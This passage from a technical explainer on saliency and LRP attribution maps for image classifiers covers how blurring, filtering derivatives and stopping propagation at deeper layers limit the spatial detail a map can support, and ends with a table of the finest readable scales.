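The proposed explanation starts from the fact that gradient×input values add up to the logit, apart from the contribution of the biases. If each part of the logit depends on a small area of the image, adding up the values over that area recovers that part. Batch normalisation moves much of the information into the biases, which the sum leaves out. This explanation is incomplete, because the biases of VGG-16 also absorbed most of the logit under LRP-0. The comparison of the two versions of VGG-19 is better evidence than the explanation.

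Rao and colleagues found that blurring localised better than averaging over 15 noisy copies, except for gradient×input on ResNet-18, and took a fraction of the computation. They did not blur z+ maps, and there is little reason to, because these maps are already smooth and have no negative values to cancel.

Blurring a map makes it show what each pixel's neighbourhood contributed instead of what the pixel itself contributed. It doesn't correct the original pixel values or fix leaks, baselines or errors in the code. It can also add relevance to the background. A pixel one standard deviation outside an object's long, straight edge receives about 16% of the object's per-pixel relevance. With K = 129, one standard deviation is 32 pixels.

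Blurring weakens small cues the most. Suppose a copyright tag of 10 by 10 pixels has a relevance of 5 per pixel and a horse has 1 per pixel over a large area. After a blur with K = 129, the tag's peak relevance is about 0.08, while the middle of the horse stays close to 1. The blurred map would hide the kind of shortcut that people use LRP to find.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) remove the fine pattern from the derivatives instead of from the finished map. They choose how much to remove for each network and method by measuring faithfulness on 1,280 images, then test the result on other images. On ResNet-50, this raised the faithfulness of gradient×input from 0.20 to 0.26 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. Their comparison did not include LRP.

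Their experiments also suggest that much of the fine pattern reflects little of what the network has learned. The pattern grew at each max-pooling layer, even in an untrained ResNet-50, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. Filtered derivatives predicted the effect of small changes in the image almost as well as unfiltered derivatives did.

However, filtering the derivatives first breaks conservation. On the grainy wall, the derivatives alternate between −1 and 1. Averaging them in pairs gives 0, so every pixel gets a relevance of 0 even though the logit is 3. Averaging the finished relevance in the same pairs gives each pixel 0.5, and the total is still 3.

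### Stopping at a deeper layer

LRP can also stop at a convolutional layer. Adding up the relevance of all the neurons at each position gives a grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Stopping within the fully connected layers doesn't work, because their neurons have no spatial position.

These maps localise better because the relevance has passed through fewer layers, so opposing contributions have grown less. The neurons also respond to larger and more specific patterns. An edge detector near the input responds to both cats and road markings, whereas a neuron near the output may respond mainly to ears.

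As with GradCAM, computing the map at a late layer is a much easier task than computing it at the input, because the map explains only the layers above. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the network has already mostly recognised the cat, and the map only needs to show where the "cat" neurons are active.

An enlarged map from a coarser layer also can't show which pixels activated that layer's neurons. The neurons are centred 16 pixels apart in the image, but each one depends on a window of 196 by 196 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. A neuron centred on a cat may be activated by the road around it, and the enlarged map would still mark the cat, making the background look irrelevant when it isn't.

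*Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) handles this more cautiously by spreading each neuron's relevance evenly over its whole window. It compares coarse and fine maps of a convolutional network and a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007. The coarse maps showed the areas the classifiers relied on most, and the fine maps showed the details they responded to. In a photograph of a dog in snow, the Fisher vector classifier also responded to black pebbles that looked like eyes. For "chair", only the fine map made it clear that this classifier mostly used the chair itself. These are individual examples without measurements, but they show the kind of detail that a coarse map leaves out.

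Stopping the propagation early avoids errors from the first-layer baseline and the lower convolutional layers but doesn't correct them. If the road is already red at the last convolutional layer, the cause may be a rule or connection above that layer, or the network may use the road. If the red appears only further down, the cause is probably in the lower layers.

### The finest scale a map supports

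No single patch size suits every map. Muzellec and colleagues found that the best amount of filtering varied between networks and even between methods on the same network. One can find the scale for a given map by starting with patches of 2 by 2 pixels and doubling their width until the ranking of the patches stays nearly the same when the grid moves by half a patch and when the image receives invisible noise. The way someone made the map sets a further limit:

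| Map | Finest scale to read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 or ε-rule at the pixels | The patch size found by doubling | Smaller patches have totals that depend on which values happen to cancel |
| z+-rule, or a composite that relies on it | The smallest patches whose shares differ between the class and an unrelated one | Finer detail may be the same for every class |
| Flat rule or w²-rule in the first layer | The width of the first filters, 11 pixels in AlexNet and 3 in VGG-16 | These rules ignore the pixel values within the window |
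| Average over noisy copies | The smallest patches on which two halves of the copies agree | Finer differences are left over from the noise |
| Gaussian blur | Twice the standard deviation | Two equal spots closer than this merge into one |
| Map from a deeper layer | The window of one neuron, 196 pixels at the top of VGG-16 | The evidence may come from anywhere in the window |

If several rows apply, the coarsest limit counts. Suppose an LRP-0 map of the cat on the road becomes stable at 16 pixels, and someone then blurs it with a standard deviation of 12 pixels. The limit is now 24 pixels. The map can suggest that the strip of road beside the paws matters, but it can't show whether a 5-pixel-wide painted line within that strip does. Testing the line requires painting over it and recomputing the logit.
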